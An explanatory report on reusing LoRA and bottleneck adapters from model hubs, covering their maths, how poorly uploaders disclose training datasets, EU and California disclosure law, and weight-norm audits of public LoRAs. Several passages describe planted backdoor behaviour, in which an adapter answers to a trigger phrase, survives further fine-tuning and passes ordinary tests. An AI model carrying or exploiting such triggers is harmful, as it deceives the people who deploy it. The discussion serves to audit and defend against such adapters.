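# Reusing Pretrained Adapters from Model Hubs: Where They Come From, What They Were Trained On and What They Pass On

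## What a pretrained adapter is and how it ends up inside a classifier

A pretrained adapter is a small file of numbers that changes the behaviour of a much larger machine-learning model. Somebody trains it for one job, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and uploads it to a hub, a public site where people share models and adapters. The company Hugging Face runs one of the main hubs. AdapterHub, which researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and elsewhere started in 2020, hosts only adapters. Anyone can download an adapter, attach it to a copy of the large model and build on the result. If the result is a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, its decisions depend partly on the adapter's training data, which the classifier's owner did not choose and may never have seen.

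The large model is called the base model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that its makers set by training it on a large amount of text. A base model has from around a hundred million to hundreds of billions of weights. The older way to fit it to a new task is full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight and produces a complete new model for each task. Adapter training keeps the base model's weights frozen, which means that the model still uses them but training changes only a small set of added weights. The adapter's source dataset is the set of examples used to train these added weights, not the text used to train the base model.

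### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

Language models of this kind are mostly transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector $h$, a list of numbers that every layer revises. The two main types of adapter change this process at different points.

A bottleneck adapter is an extra miniature layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced the version for text, which computes

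$$h \leftarrow h + W_{up}\, f(W_{down}\, h)$$

The matrix $W_{down}$ shortens the vector considerably, $f$ applies a non-linear function (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and $W_{up}$ restores the result to the original length. The adapter then adds this correction to $h$. Both matrices start close to zero, so the correction is negligible at first and the adapted model begins as a near copy of the base model. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, Houlsby and colleagues' adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many weights per task.

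The size follows from the formula. BERT-base, a widely used base model from Google, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. With a bottleneck of 48, the two matrices hold 2 × 768 × 48 = 73,728 weights, and adding one constant for each output number brings the total to 74,544. One adapter in each layer makes 894,528. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every layer, which doubles the figure.

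LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no layer. It changes the matrices that the base model already has. Where the base model multiplies a vector by a matrix $W$, a LoRA replaces $W$ with

$$W + sBA$$

Here $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is the rank, $r$. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) sets $s$ to a constant divided by $r$ and starts $B$ at zero, so a new LoRA has no effect until training begins. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, which is 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

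The product $sBA$ has the same shape as $W$, so a user can merge the adapter into the base model by adding the two together once and keeping only the sum. A merged model runs as fast as the base model. A bottleneck adapter cannot be merged this way because the function $f$ sits between its two matrices, so it adds running time at every layer. Hu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 21% and 30% for two bottleneck designs in a mid-sized model that handled one short text at a time. Merging also makes it harder to trace where a model came from, because no separate adapter file remains and only someone who has the original base model can recover the change, by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights.

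### Small files

For BERT-base, an adapter with a bottleneck of 48 takes up 3.5 megabytes, compared with 440 megabytes for the model. Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues (2020) calculated in *AdapterHub* that two fully fine-tuned copies of BERT-base take up as much space as one copy with 125 adapters. The saving is larger for bigger models. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred versions therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, including GPT-3 itself, instead of 35 terabytes.

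An adapter file of a few megabytes is cheap to host and quick to download, and AdapterHub's library can fetch an adapter and add it to a model with one line of code. In *Adapters*, Poth, Sterz and colleagues (2023) counted over 700 adapters available to the library's users. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) put the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands.

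An adapter download contains little. In a tutorial by the AI company Thinking Machines, a finished LoRA is a folder of two files. One holds the weights, and the other is a short configuration file that lists the base model's name, the rank, the scaling constant and the matrices that the LoRA alters. A hub page usually adds a model card, which is a description written by the uploader or generated from a template, but Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* notes that an adapter loads without one.

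### Measuring the weight change

The product $sBA$ is the weight change $\Delta W$, the entry-by-entry difference between the adapted matrix and the original. Researchers who compare LoRAs often work with $\Delta W$ instead of $B$ and $A$ because different pairs can have the same product. For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ changes the file but not the model's behavior.

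The Frobenius norm measures the size of $\Delta W$ as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hu and colleagues found that one weight matrix in the middle of GPT-3 had a norm of 61.95, while the change that a rank-4 LoRA made to it had a norm of 6.91.

Singular values describe how that size is spread. Any matrix acts like a set of separate channels, each of which picks out one direction in the incoming vector, multiplies it by some factor and sends it out along one direction of the outgoing vector. The factors are the singular values, and their squares add up to the square of the Frobenius norm. Two small matrices show why both measures are useful:

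$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have a norm of 5. The left one has singular values of 4 and 3, so it acts on two directions, while the right one has 5 and 0, so it acts on only one. A rank-1 LoRA produces a matrix like the right one, here by multiplying the column (2, 1) by the row (1, 2). A LoRA of rank $r$ has at most $r$ nonzero singular values. A bottleneck adapter has no single $\Delta W$ to measure, because its effect varies with the input.

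Hu and colleagues used these directions to see what a LoRA does to its base model. Along the directions in which their rank-4 LoRA acted, the original matrix had a norm of only 0.32, while the LoRA's own norm was 6.91, more than twenty times as large. They concluded that a LoRA mostly amplifies features that the base model has already learned but does not emphasise. If that is right in general, an adapter's effect depends on the particular base model as well as on the adapter file.

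### An invented case: film reviews and customer complaints

Suppose a firm wants to sort customer complaints, and an engineer finds a sentiment adapter for BERT-base on a hub. Its card lists film reviews as the source dataset. AdapterHub's *Quick Start* uses a real adapter of this kind, trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative. The guide shows how to load the adapter into BERT and get a label for the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun."

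To produce a label, a model with an adapter also needs a classification head, a last layer that turns the final vector into one score per category. Heads are small: for BERT-base and two categories, a single linear layer has 1,538 parameters. The firm can use the downloaded file in four ways, which differ in how much of the uploader's work stays in the downstream classifier, the one the firm ends up running.

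The firm can load the adapter together with the head that the uploader trained. Uploaders often supply both, and AdapterHub's *Prediction Heads* encourages them to. The firm then trains nothing, but it inherits the two categories, the boundary between them and every association learned from the film reviews. For example, the classifier could count "unpredictable" as praise because reviewers use it that way about thrillers, even when a customer is complaining about a boiler. Since nearly all complaints are negative, the firm would probably end up reading the score as a measure of urgency, though the head was not trained to measure that. Hugging Face also warns that if an uploader forgets to list the head among the parts to save, the software creates a new one with random weights at the next loading, which would make the labels meaningless even though the adapter was intact.

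A second option is to keep the adapter frozen, discard its head and train a new one on a few hundred complaints that staff have sorted into, say, billing, delivery and faulty goods. This removes the film reviewers' categories, but their influence remains in the vectors that the new head receives. If the adapter has sharpened the contrast between pleased and displeased language and blurred the difference between a late parcel and a wrong invoice, delivery and billing complaints will be harder for the head to separate. If the reviews linked certain names or dialects with low ratings, the vectors could keep that link, and the new head could use it if it happened to match a pattern in the firm's few hundred examples.

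The firm can also use the adapter as a starting point and continue training its weights on complaints. Hu and colleagues did this with a LoRA they had trained themselves on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may or may not follow from the first. They used it as the starting point for three smaller tasks. On one of these, RTE, which also involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 87.4% when training started from the MNLI LoRA and 85.2% when it didn't. However, the two set-ups also differed in batch size and text length, and the spread between runs was about as large as the gap. Further training can overwrite what the adapter learned earlier, but it corrects only behaviour that the new examples involve. This matters most for planted behaviour, which somebody has deliberately trained into an adapter and which appears only on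 certain inputs, such as those containing a particular phrase. If no complaint in the training set contains the phrase, the training does little to change the adapter's response to it.

Finally, the firm can combine several adapters, perhaps the one for film reviews with another trained on customer-service chats. With LoRAs this means adding a weighted sum of their weight changes to the base model:

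$$W + \lambda_1 \Delta W_1 + \lambda_2 \Delta W_2$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly each adapter counts. Some software averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, which takes less storage but is not equivalent. Multiplying the averages produces extra terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, that belong to neither adapter. *LoRA Merging with SVD*, a 2025 conference paper, found that these terms interfere and lower performance. Any adapter in the mixture can contribute skills, biases and faults. Merging may weaken a fault, or another adapter may cancel it, but if a fault does appear, the firm will have trouble telling which file it came from. Liu and colleagues merged LoRAs that strangers had uploaded and saw little gain over training a new LoRA on the same labelled examples.

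The firm could also train its own adapter from scratch, if it has enough labelled complaints. Houlsby and colleagues tested this approach on a database of real customer complaints, where adapters reached 55.4% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 55.9%. The firm's classifier would then inherit nothing from another adapter, though it would still inherit from BERT.

### Four questions about a downloaded file

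Before using the film-review adapter, the engineer may want to know who published it, which base model it fits, which dataset it was trained on and how it behaves. People tend to confuse these questions and easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the rest.

The publisher is the easiest to look up. AdapterHub's *Loading Pre-Trained Adapters* shows a command that lists each adapter with its base model and its uploader's username. The username identifies an account, but the account's owner may have copied the adapter from somewhere else instead of training it. Even a well-known laboratory can train an adapter on badly labelled reviews.

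An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, as Pfeiffer and colleagues point out. The configuration file normally names that model, but the name can be wrong. When Liu and colleagues gathered LoRAs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, they had to discard some whose matrices were the wrong shape for it. A matching shape does not prove that the base model is right, because different models can share dimensions. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a later model built on the same plan, take adapters of identical size, so an adapter for one would fit into the other but produce nonsense. Knowing the base model also does not reveal what data an adapter was trained on. After filtering, Liu and colleagues had 958 LoRAs for the same Llama model, from many uploaders and with very different training.

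The engineer usually depends on the card to identify the source dataset. AdapterHub asked uploaders to name the dataset on its form for new adapters, and its card for one question-answering adapter lists the base model, the dataset and the head included with the file. All of this is declared, meaning that the uploader states it, and it counts as verified only once somebody else has checked it against independent evidence. The same goes for the rest of an adapter's provenance, the record of who made it, from which base model, on which data and by what procedure. Liu and colleagues had no access to the training data of the LoRAs they collected, so when a merging method needed that data, they had to substitute a rough estimate from the weights.

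Verifying an adapter's training dataset does not establish how the adapter will behave. Poth and colleagues repeatedly trained adapters for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, varying the learning rate, training length and adapter settings. The best bottleneck adapter with one module per layer classified 95.2% of the test sentences correctly, but the standard deviation across all settings was 13 percentage points. For LoRA, the best result was 95.0% and the standard deviation was 8 points. Two uploaders could therefore both truthfully write "SST-2, RoBERTa-base" on their cards and offer files of very different quality.

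To learn how the adapter behaves, the firm has to run it, ideally on its own complaints. Suppose staff label 500 of them and the classifier sorts 450 correctly. The firm can now estimate how well the classifier handles similar complaints, but it still can't tell what the source dataset was, because adapters trained on quite different data can reach the same score. If someone has tampered with the adapter so that it responds to a phrase that none of the 500 complaints contains, it can still score as well as a clean one.

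## What uploaders are asked to disclose and what they do disclose

The engineer who found the film-review adapter has to trust the uploader about which dataset it was trained on. Whether the uploader names a dataset largely depends on the upload form. AdapterHub's original form made the dataset hard to leave out, but the process that replaced it makes the dataset an optional label.

### From a metadata file to a typed tag

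To publish an adapter on AdapterHub in 2020, an uploader zipped the weights together with the configuration file, put the zip file on a public server and filled in a plain-text metadata file. According to Pfeiffer and colleagues, its fields included the address of the weights, the dataset, the adapter's architecture, a description of the training procedure and the uploader's GitHub and Twitter names. The uploader then submitted the metadata file as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository that its maintainers can accept or reject. Once the automatic checks had passed, the website rebuilt itself to include the new adapter.

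The dataset also determined where an adapter appeared on the site. Visitors first chose between tasks and languages, then picked a kind of task, such as sentiment analysis, and then a dataset, such as SST, the parent collection of SST-2. The site showed adapters only after this last step, so an adapter with no named dataset would have had no place in the listing.

AdapterHub's old repository contains scripts that check the form of adapters and metadata files. They rely on one software library that compares a file with a template and another that can load weights. Such scripts can detect an empty field or a damaged file, but not whether an uploader who wrote "SST-2" actually trained on SST-2. A maintainer might have noticed something odd, since the repository received only 61 pull requests, of which 56 were merged. About half came from four of AdapterHub's own developers, who presumably knew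 what data they had used.

That process no longer exists. AdapterHub's *Recent Releases of adapters* shows that the move to Hugging Face happened in stages. In 2021 the developers added commands for loading adapters from Hugging Face and uploading them there. In 2024 they marked the old repository as outdated in the documentation, then redirected downloads to copies on Hugging Face, and in August removed the option to load from the repository. The repository is now an archive, with a notice directing new uploaders to Hugging Face.

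An uploader now runs a single command. In the example in AdapterHub's *Integration with Hugging Face's Model Hub*, the command contains a name for the new page, the adapter's name and the setting `datasets_tag="imdb"`, which refers to IMDB, another set of film reviews. The software creates the page under the uploader's account, writes a default card and uploads the weights. AdapterHub's website then lists the adapter automatically. The guide recommends the dataset tag because it helps with categorisation. Nobody has to approve the upload. Under the old procedure, uploaders had to name a dataset and their answer went to a second person, although this would not have caught a false name either.

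### What the Hugging Face fields hold

A model card on Hugging Face is a text file with a short header that software can read. For the film-review adapter, the header might contain these lines:

```
base_model: google-bert/bert-base-uncased
datasets:
  - stanfordnlp/sst2
license: apache-2.0
```

Hugging Face turns the header entries into tags on the adapter's page, so visitors can search for everything tagged with a given dataset or base model. The rest of the card is free text. An uploader can describe the training data in the header, in the free text, in both, or in neither.

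The training software writes the configuration file, `adapter_config.json`, and automatically fills in the base model's name. The file has no field for the source dataset, so uploaders who add no information of their own usually disclose the base model but not the data.

Little is done to verify what uploaders disclose. Loading an adapter sometimes reveals that its card names the wrong base model, but there is no such test for datasets, because the adapter runs equally well whatever dataset the card lists. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of how adapters affect the safety of language models, notes that Hugging Face does not enforce a standard card and that any field may be missing or incomplete.

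The model card header accepts dataset names that can't be matched to any dataset on Hugging Face. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,514 different dataset names from model cards and matched 10,193 of them to datasets on the site. The other 2,321, nearly a fifth, may have been misspelt, deleted, private or never on the site. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that the most common entry in the dataset field across the whole hub was "imagefolder", the name of a software routine for loading pictures from a folder. The training software probably copied this name into the header when uploaders used images from their own disks, so a program that counts dataset tags will count these models as having disclosed their data.

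Uploaders also often declare a licence without including its text. Hugging Face's policy requires the full text, but the site does not enforce this. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 4,077 models whose headers listed one of three common permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice are included with the work. Only 171 of the models included the text, and 132 had both the text and a copyright notice. The search would have missed a few files in unusual places, but too few to change the overall finding. The licence tag is still useful for filtering adapters, and Liu and colleagues used it to drop every LoRA without licence information before merging.

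### How many models come with a named dataset

Jewitt and colleagues also made the largest count of dataset tags. On 8 August 2025 they collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Of these, 136,890 (7.1%) had at least one training dataset listed in the header, and 568,496 (29.6%) had a base model listed. Some gaps are expected, because a model trained from scratch has no base model and a copy that was only compressed involves no new training data. But these exceptions are unlikely to account for most of the 93% with no dataset tag.

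According to Jewitt and colleagues, an earlier survey by Pepe and colleagues, published in 2024, found that about 14% of Hugging Face models declared training data in their metadata. If the two surveys counted in the same way, the share has since halved. The number of models declaring training data may well have risen, because the hub grew so quickly.

Model cards, by contrast, have become more common. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found 21,902 non-empty cards for the 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022, or 40%. By 2025 the hub had 1.86 million models, and Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of them. Software now writes many cards, however, so the increase is less encouraging than it looks. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Laufer and colleagues also traced families of models,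 in which people fine-tune a model and others fine-tune the result. Cards further down the family were shorter and relied more on templates and automatic text. Laufer and colleagues excluded adapters when measuring the resemblance between family members, so the trend may differ for adapters, but an adapter is always at least one step down from its base model.

Popular models give a very different picture. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, which came to 2,875 models and about half of all downloads. They paid trained annotators to read the cards and, where necessary, the accompanying papers and code. The results are shares of downloads:

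| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Named but not available | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed at all | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The remainder went to models that gave only a general description, such as "web data". On these figures, someone who picks a model by its download count is now about as likely to get no information on the training data as to get a dataset they can inspect. The table doesn't show that the typical uploader became more secretive, because part of the fall reflects a change in what people download. In the early years they favoured small models such as BERT, trained on well-known public text, but by 2025 large commercial models with undisclosed data accounted for a large share of downloads.

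*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) is the survey closest to the engineer's situation. In August 2024 the researchers found 1,207 models on Hugging Face that sort text into positive, negative and neutral, and kept the 500 most downloaded. Four annotators marked 39 items on each model's card as fully described, partly described or missing. Nearly 68% of the cards gave no information about training data. About 15%, or some 77, disclosed the training datasets, and roughly 55 of those models were trained on one or more of three collections: tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news.

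The same annotators also found that 23% of the models gave their outputs names such as "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1" without explaining which one meant positive. An engineer who noticed the problem could work out the meanings by trying a few clearly positive or negative sentences.

Kadasi and colleagues also compared the accuracy scores on the cards with results from their own tests and concluded that about 88% of the uploaders who reported a score had overstated it. That conclusion goes too far, because they seldom knew which data an uploader had tested on and used three benchmark collections instead. A model that does well on one kind of text will often do worse on another, so a lower score in their tests doesn't show that the uploader exaggerated. The result is better evidence that a card's score poorly predicts performance on different text.

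### Why the rates differ

The share of models with disclosed training data ranges from 7% to almost 80% across these surveys, and most of the variation comes from differences in counting methods.

Jewitt and colleagues looked for a tag in the header, whereas Longpre's and Kadasi's annotators read what the uploader had written. Reading finds disclosures that a tag search misses. For example, one card in Kadasi and colleagues' sample had no entry for training data in the proper place but named an Amazon review collection in its opening description, and the annotators gave it partial credit. This kind of reading would be hard to automate across the hub, because uploaders organise their cards however they like. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section headings in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 38 for information about training.

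Popularity matters even more. Suppose a hub has 1,000 models, and the 10 most popular receive 90% of the downloads, in equal shares. Training data is disclosed for 8 of those 10 and for 50 of the other 990, which share the remaining downloads equally. Those 58 models are only 5.8% of the hub but account for over 72% of its downloads. Downloads on Hugging Face are similarly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues discarded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of the downloads. Among Kadasi and colleagues' 1,207 sentiment models, the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads.

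Popular models also have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face scored higher for documentation than the bottom 1,000. Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between how complete a card was and how highly its model ranked by downloads. People may prefer models they can read about, or uploaders may put more work into a card once a model has an audience. The correlation between complete cards and accurate results was much weaker, at about 0.2.

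The surveys also differed in whose data they counted. When Jewitt and colleagues narrowed their sample to models with at least one "like", plus the models those were built on, they could link 39,942 of 152,246 (26%) to a dataset. They accepted a dataset declared by any ancestor, so an adapter could count as linked because the makers of its base model had listed their pretraining text, even if the adapter's own source dataset was unknown. Longpre and colleagues' annotators ignored the base model's data and marked a model derived from BERT as undisclosed if its uploader mentioned no further data. This second rule is the right one for anyone reusing an adapter.

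### Figures for adapters alone

Most of these surveys mix adapters with complete models. Longpre and colleagues found that models made with adapters and similar methods received only 8.8% of downloads in 2025, so the surveys' results mostly describe complete models.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* comes closest to a count for adapters. Among 833,149 Hugging Face models with valid metadata, it found 50,465 that had both an adapter configuration file and the tag for Hugging Face's adapter software. Of these, 48,007 used LoRA. The most common dataset was tweet_eval, a collection of labelled tweets, which appeared in only 432 adapters. The five most common datasets together therefore appeared in at most five times that many, or 2,160, which is about 4% of the adapters.

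This figure would miss adapters that name any of the thousands of rarer datasets, so it is not a disclosure rate. The share of all adapters that name a dataset could be higher or lower than the 7.1% for all models. Training software sometimes fills in the dataset tag automatically, which would raise the share, but many hobbyists train on private files that have no name on the hub, which would lower it.

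Better information is available for LoRAs that generate images. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the cards and file metadata of 63,288 such LoRAs from a large hosting platform. They wanted to know whether a moderator looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could rely on an uploader's description. They found that the amount of information depended mainly on which program the uploader had used for training. One program, used for 21% of the LoRAs, saved a detailed record in the file, including the learning rate, information about the image set and how often particular words appeared in the captions. Another, used for 45%, recorded only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. The remaining LoRAs varied in how much information they included.

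Africa and colleagues could, however, identify the base model's family for 98.1% of the LoRAs. In Jewitt and colleagues' count, 29.6% of all models declared a base model. A LoRA is useless without its base model, so uploaders have good reason to name it, but users don't need the source dataset to run the adapter.

Because software writes the record automatically, a careless uploader will not leave it out, as they might a card. A dishonest uploader can still edit or delete it before uploading, since, as Africa and colleagues point out, uploaders control the metadata as well. The record therefore counts as declared information, like the card.

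### What a true dataset name leaves out

If the uploader truthfully lists a dataset on the film-review adapter's card, the engineer knows roughly what kind of text the adapter learned from, but still doesn't know several other things that could affect the complaints classifier.

The Hugging Face tag gives a dataset's name but no date or version number, so it doesn't show which version an adapter was trained on. SST, for example, has a version with five grades of sentiment and another, SST-2, with two. An adapter trained on SST-2 has had no neutral examples to learn from, which matters for complaints, because many customers simply state what went wrong. A dataset can also be withdrawn while old cards still point to it. Kadasi and colleagues wanted to use the Amazon reviews on which many sentiment models had been trained, but the publisher had withdrawn the official version, so they used a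 copy from another account.

An uploader who names a dataset may have used only part of it or changed its labels. The Amazon reviews have five ratings, but Kadasi and colleagues needed three, so they discarded the two-star and four-star reviews. Another researcher could have merged ratings instead, for example by labelling four-star reviews as positive. Both could write the same dataset name on the card, but the first adapter would have been trained without any mildly negative or mildly positive reviews.

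It may also be unclear which examples the uploader held back for testing. The collection of financial-news sentences has no standard split, so Kadasi and colleagues had to make their own, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. If an engineer downloads an adapter trained on that collection and tests it on a random sample of the same sentences, the adapter will probably have been trained on most of the sample, and its score will be too high.

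Training software can shorten the data without the uploader noticing. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of LoRAs trained on single documents, set a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per example, which was enough for every example in the study. The same researchers had trained some earlier adapters with the software's default limit of 1,024, which cuts longer examples short. A card for either kind of adapter would list the same data. Film-review sentences are too short for this to matter, but long complaint letters might lose their endings before an adapter is trained on them.

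Some datasets combine material from older ones. *κ-LoRA* (2026), which proposes a faster way of training LoRAs, used pissa-dataset for its text-generation experiments. This collection repackages material from at least three older datasets, MetaMathQA, Code-Feedback and WizardLM, in a common format and under a single licence. Someone who sees only the tag "pissa-dataset" on an adapter cannot tell whether it was trained on mathematics, programming or conversation, or whether the original publishers agreed to the new licence.

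An adapter's training set can also include data that the uploader added. *MarineSparkLM-4B* (2026) describes a LoRA for answering questions about marine engineering, trained on 2,295 question-and-answer pairs, of which people wrote only 114. When the researchers trained on those 114 alone, the model soon memorised them and got worse on new questions. They therefore had the base model write more pairs from 1,197 passages in their collection of technical texts, and removed 46 that were off-topic, including a group about spacecraft thrusters. The remaining machine-written pairs made up 95% of the final set. Any of the base model's mistakes that the filtering missed went into the adapter's training. The paper explains this in detail, but someone who saw only a tag naming a set of marine engineering questions would learn none of it.

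The engineer could look up the dataset's own page for more detail, but how much is there again depends on the dataset's popularity. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every section that Hugging Face's community recommends, compared with 7.9% among datasets that nobody had downloaded. The engineer would therefore probably find more about SST-2, which is famous and well documented, than about a set of complaints that a stranger collected for one adapter.

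An uploader could close most of these gaps by adding a few lines that the Hugging Face header does not require. These would give the exact version of the dataset, the script that prepared it, the number of examples after filtering and a note on any machine-generated text.

### Disclosure duties in the EU and California

Two laws require some developers to publish information about their training data, regardless of what a hub asks them to disclose. Neither law is aimed mainly at hobbyists' adapters.

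Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027. Releasing a model under an open-source licence removes some of the Act's other duties but not this one. The European Commission's template for the summary asks for the main sources and types of data, so even a complete summary would not list every document.

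Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. BERT-base took roughly $10^{20}$ operations to train and was not built to generate text. Neither BERT-base nor the film-review adapter attached to it comes under Article 53.

The uploader of an adapter for a large language model has modified a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, the uploader becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the uploader cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is normally a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The new provider's summary has to cover only the data used for the modification.

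Hardly any adapter will come close. *MarineSparkLM-4B* used a base model with about 4.1 billion weights, and one of its LoRAs trained for 1,500 steps of 8,192 tokens, or 12.3 million tokens in total. A standard estimate for full training multiplies the weights by the tokens and then by six:

$$6 \times (4.1 \times 10^9) \times (1.23 \times 10^7) \approx 3 \times 10^{17}$$

That is about one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and the estimate is somewhat high for a LoRA, which updates few weights. A hobbyist using the same base model would have to train on more than a trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts, but the margin is so wide that a somewhat different reading would change little.

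A classifier may fall under another part of the Act, depending on its use. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while software that sorts customer complaints into billing and delivery is unlikely to. The Act has separate rules on the quality of the data behind high-risk systems, with their own timetable, and these apply mainly to the company that provides the finished system. A company that supplies parts for a high-risk system must give the provider the necessary information under a written agreement. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model. A firm that built a hiring tool on a stranger's openly licensed adapter could therefore need information about the training data that the stranger had no duty under this rule to provide.

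California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images. It therefore excludes a classifier that can output only a category. The law has no computing threshold and no exemption for small or unpaid developers. A developer can be an individual, and anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as one. Fine-tuning is a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works.

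On a literal reading, this could cover a hobbyist who publishes a LoRA that gives a chatbot a new skill and makes it available to Californians. The hobbyist could reply that the law refers to AI systems and services, whereas a LoRA file does nothing until someone else attaches it to a model. The text of the law does not settle this. It is also unclear whether the law covers classifiers made from generative models, such as a version of Llama with a LoRA that answers each complaint with the word "billing" or "delivery", because the underlying model can still generate any text. A firm that uses such a classifier only internally has nothing to publish, because it has not made the system available to the public.

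Where AB 2013 applies, the developer must disclose much that a dataset tag leaves out. The required summary includes the sources of the data, the approximate number of examples, the kinds of labels, any cleaning or other changes, the period of collection and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law does not require an outside check of the summary, so a reader still relies on the developer's word.

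## Audits that open the adapter files and check them against their labels

Anyone who downloads an adapter has to take most of its card on trust, but can check the files to see which base model the configuration lists and whether the weights are large enough to change anything. Neither check needs the training data. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, applied both checks to public LoRAs and measured how much harm the rejected files did.

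A model with several merged LoRAs often gets worse at things the base model did well. While preparing a study of merging, Aharon and colleagues found that the adapters themselves caused some of this decline, which researchers usually attribute to the merging method.

### The two checks

The base-model check confirms that the `base_model_name_or_path` field in the configuration file matches the name of the model the user plans to attach the adapter to. This reveals any conflict between the declared base and the user's plan, but it doesn't verify which model the adapter was trained on, since an uploader can edit the field.

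The norm check measures the weight change across the whole model. It adds up the squared Frobenius norms for all the matrices that the LoRA alters, takes the square root and requires the result to exceed 1.0:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \lVert s B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F^2} > 1.0$$

Nobody has to build the full matrices to compute this, because

$$\lVert BA \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((B^\top B)(AA^\top)\big)$$

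where tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a rank-16 LoRA, both brackets are only 16 by 16. With the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 2) from the earlier example, each bracket equals 5, so the squared norm is 25 and the norm is 5, as before.

The threshold of 1.0 is a matter of judgement. Aharon and colleagues write that any value from 0.1 to 1.5 would have given the same verdicts, but one of the adapters they accepted has a norm of 1.07, so the range can't extend above that. The total norm also depends on how many matrices a LoRA alters. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 public LoRAs and found that 75.4% altered all seven of the main matrices in each transformer block, while 9.5% altered only two. In a model with 32 blocks, a LoRA that alters all seven changes 224 matrices, and one that alters two changes 64.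 If the change to each matrix has a norm of 0.1, the first LoRA has a total norm of 1.5 and passes, while the second has a total of 0.8 and fails.

### An empty adapter and one for another model

Aharon and colleagues picked six candidate adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct by hand. The four that passed were for mathematics (norm 16.62), programming (1.73), medicine (1.55) and general language tasks (1.07).

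One of the two rejected files was another "code" adapter, with a norm of 0.02. On ten test prompts, the model's most likely next token was the same with and without it. A LoRA has no effect before training, so a file saved too early or after a failed run does nothing. Some empty files are easy to spot by their size. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Issues with fine-tuning GPT NeoX using LoRA*, users reported that training had left them with a 443-byte adapter file. The "code" adapter took up 160 megabytes, so checking its size would not have revealed the problem.

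The other rejected file had a norm of 46.1. Its configuration listed Llama 3, but according to Aharon and colleagues, its hub page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1. The uploader may not be to blame. A March 2025 copy of the card, *Llama 3 8B Abomination LORA*, describes an experimental adapter for role-play and storytelling, lists "Llama-8B-Instruct" as the model to use it with and doesn't mention 3.1. The file list for Blackroot's *Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA* dates the upload to around May 2024, about two months before Meta released Llama 3.1. The card also had no metadata header, so it declared no base model for the hub to show as a tag.

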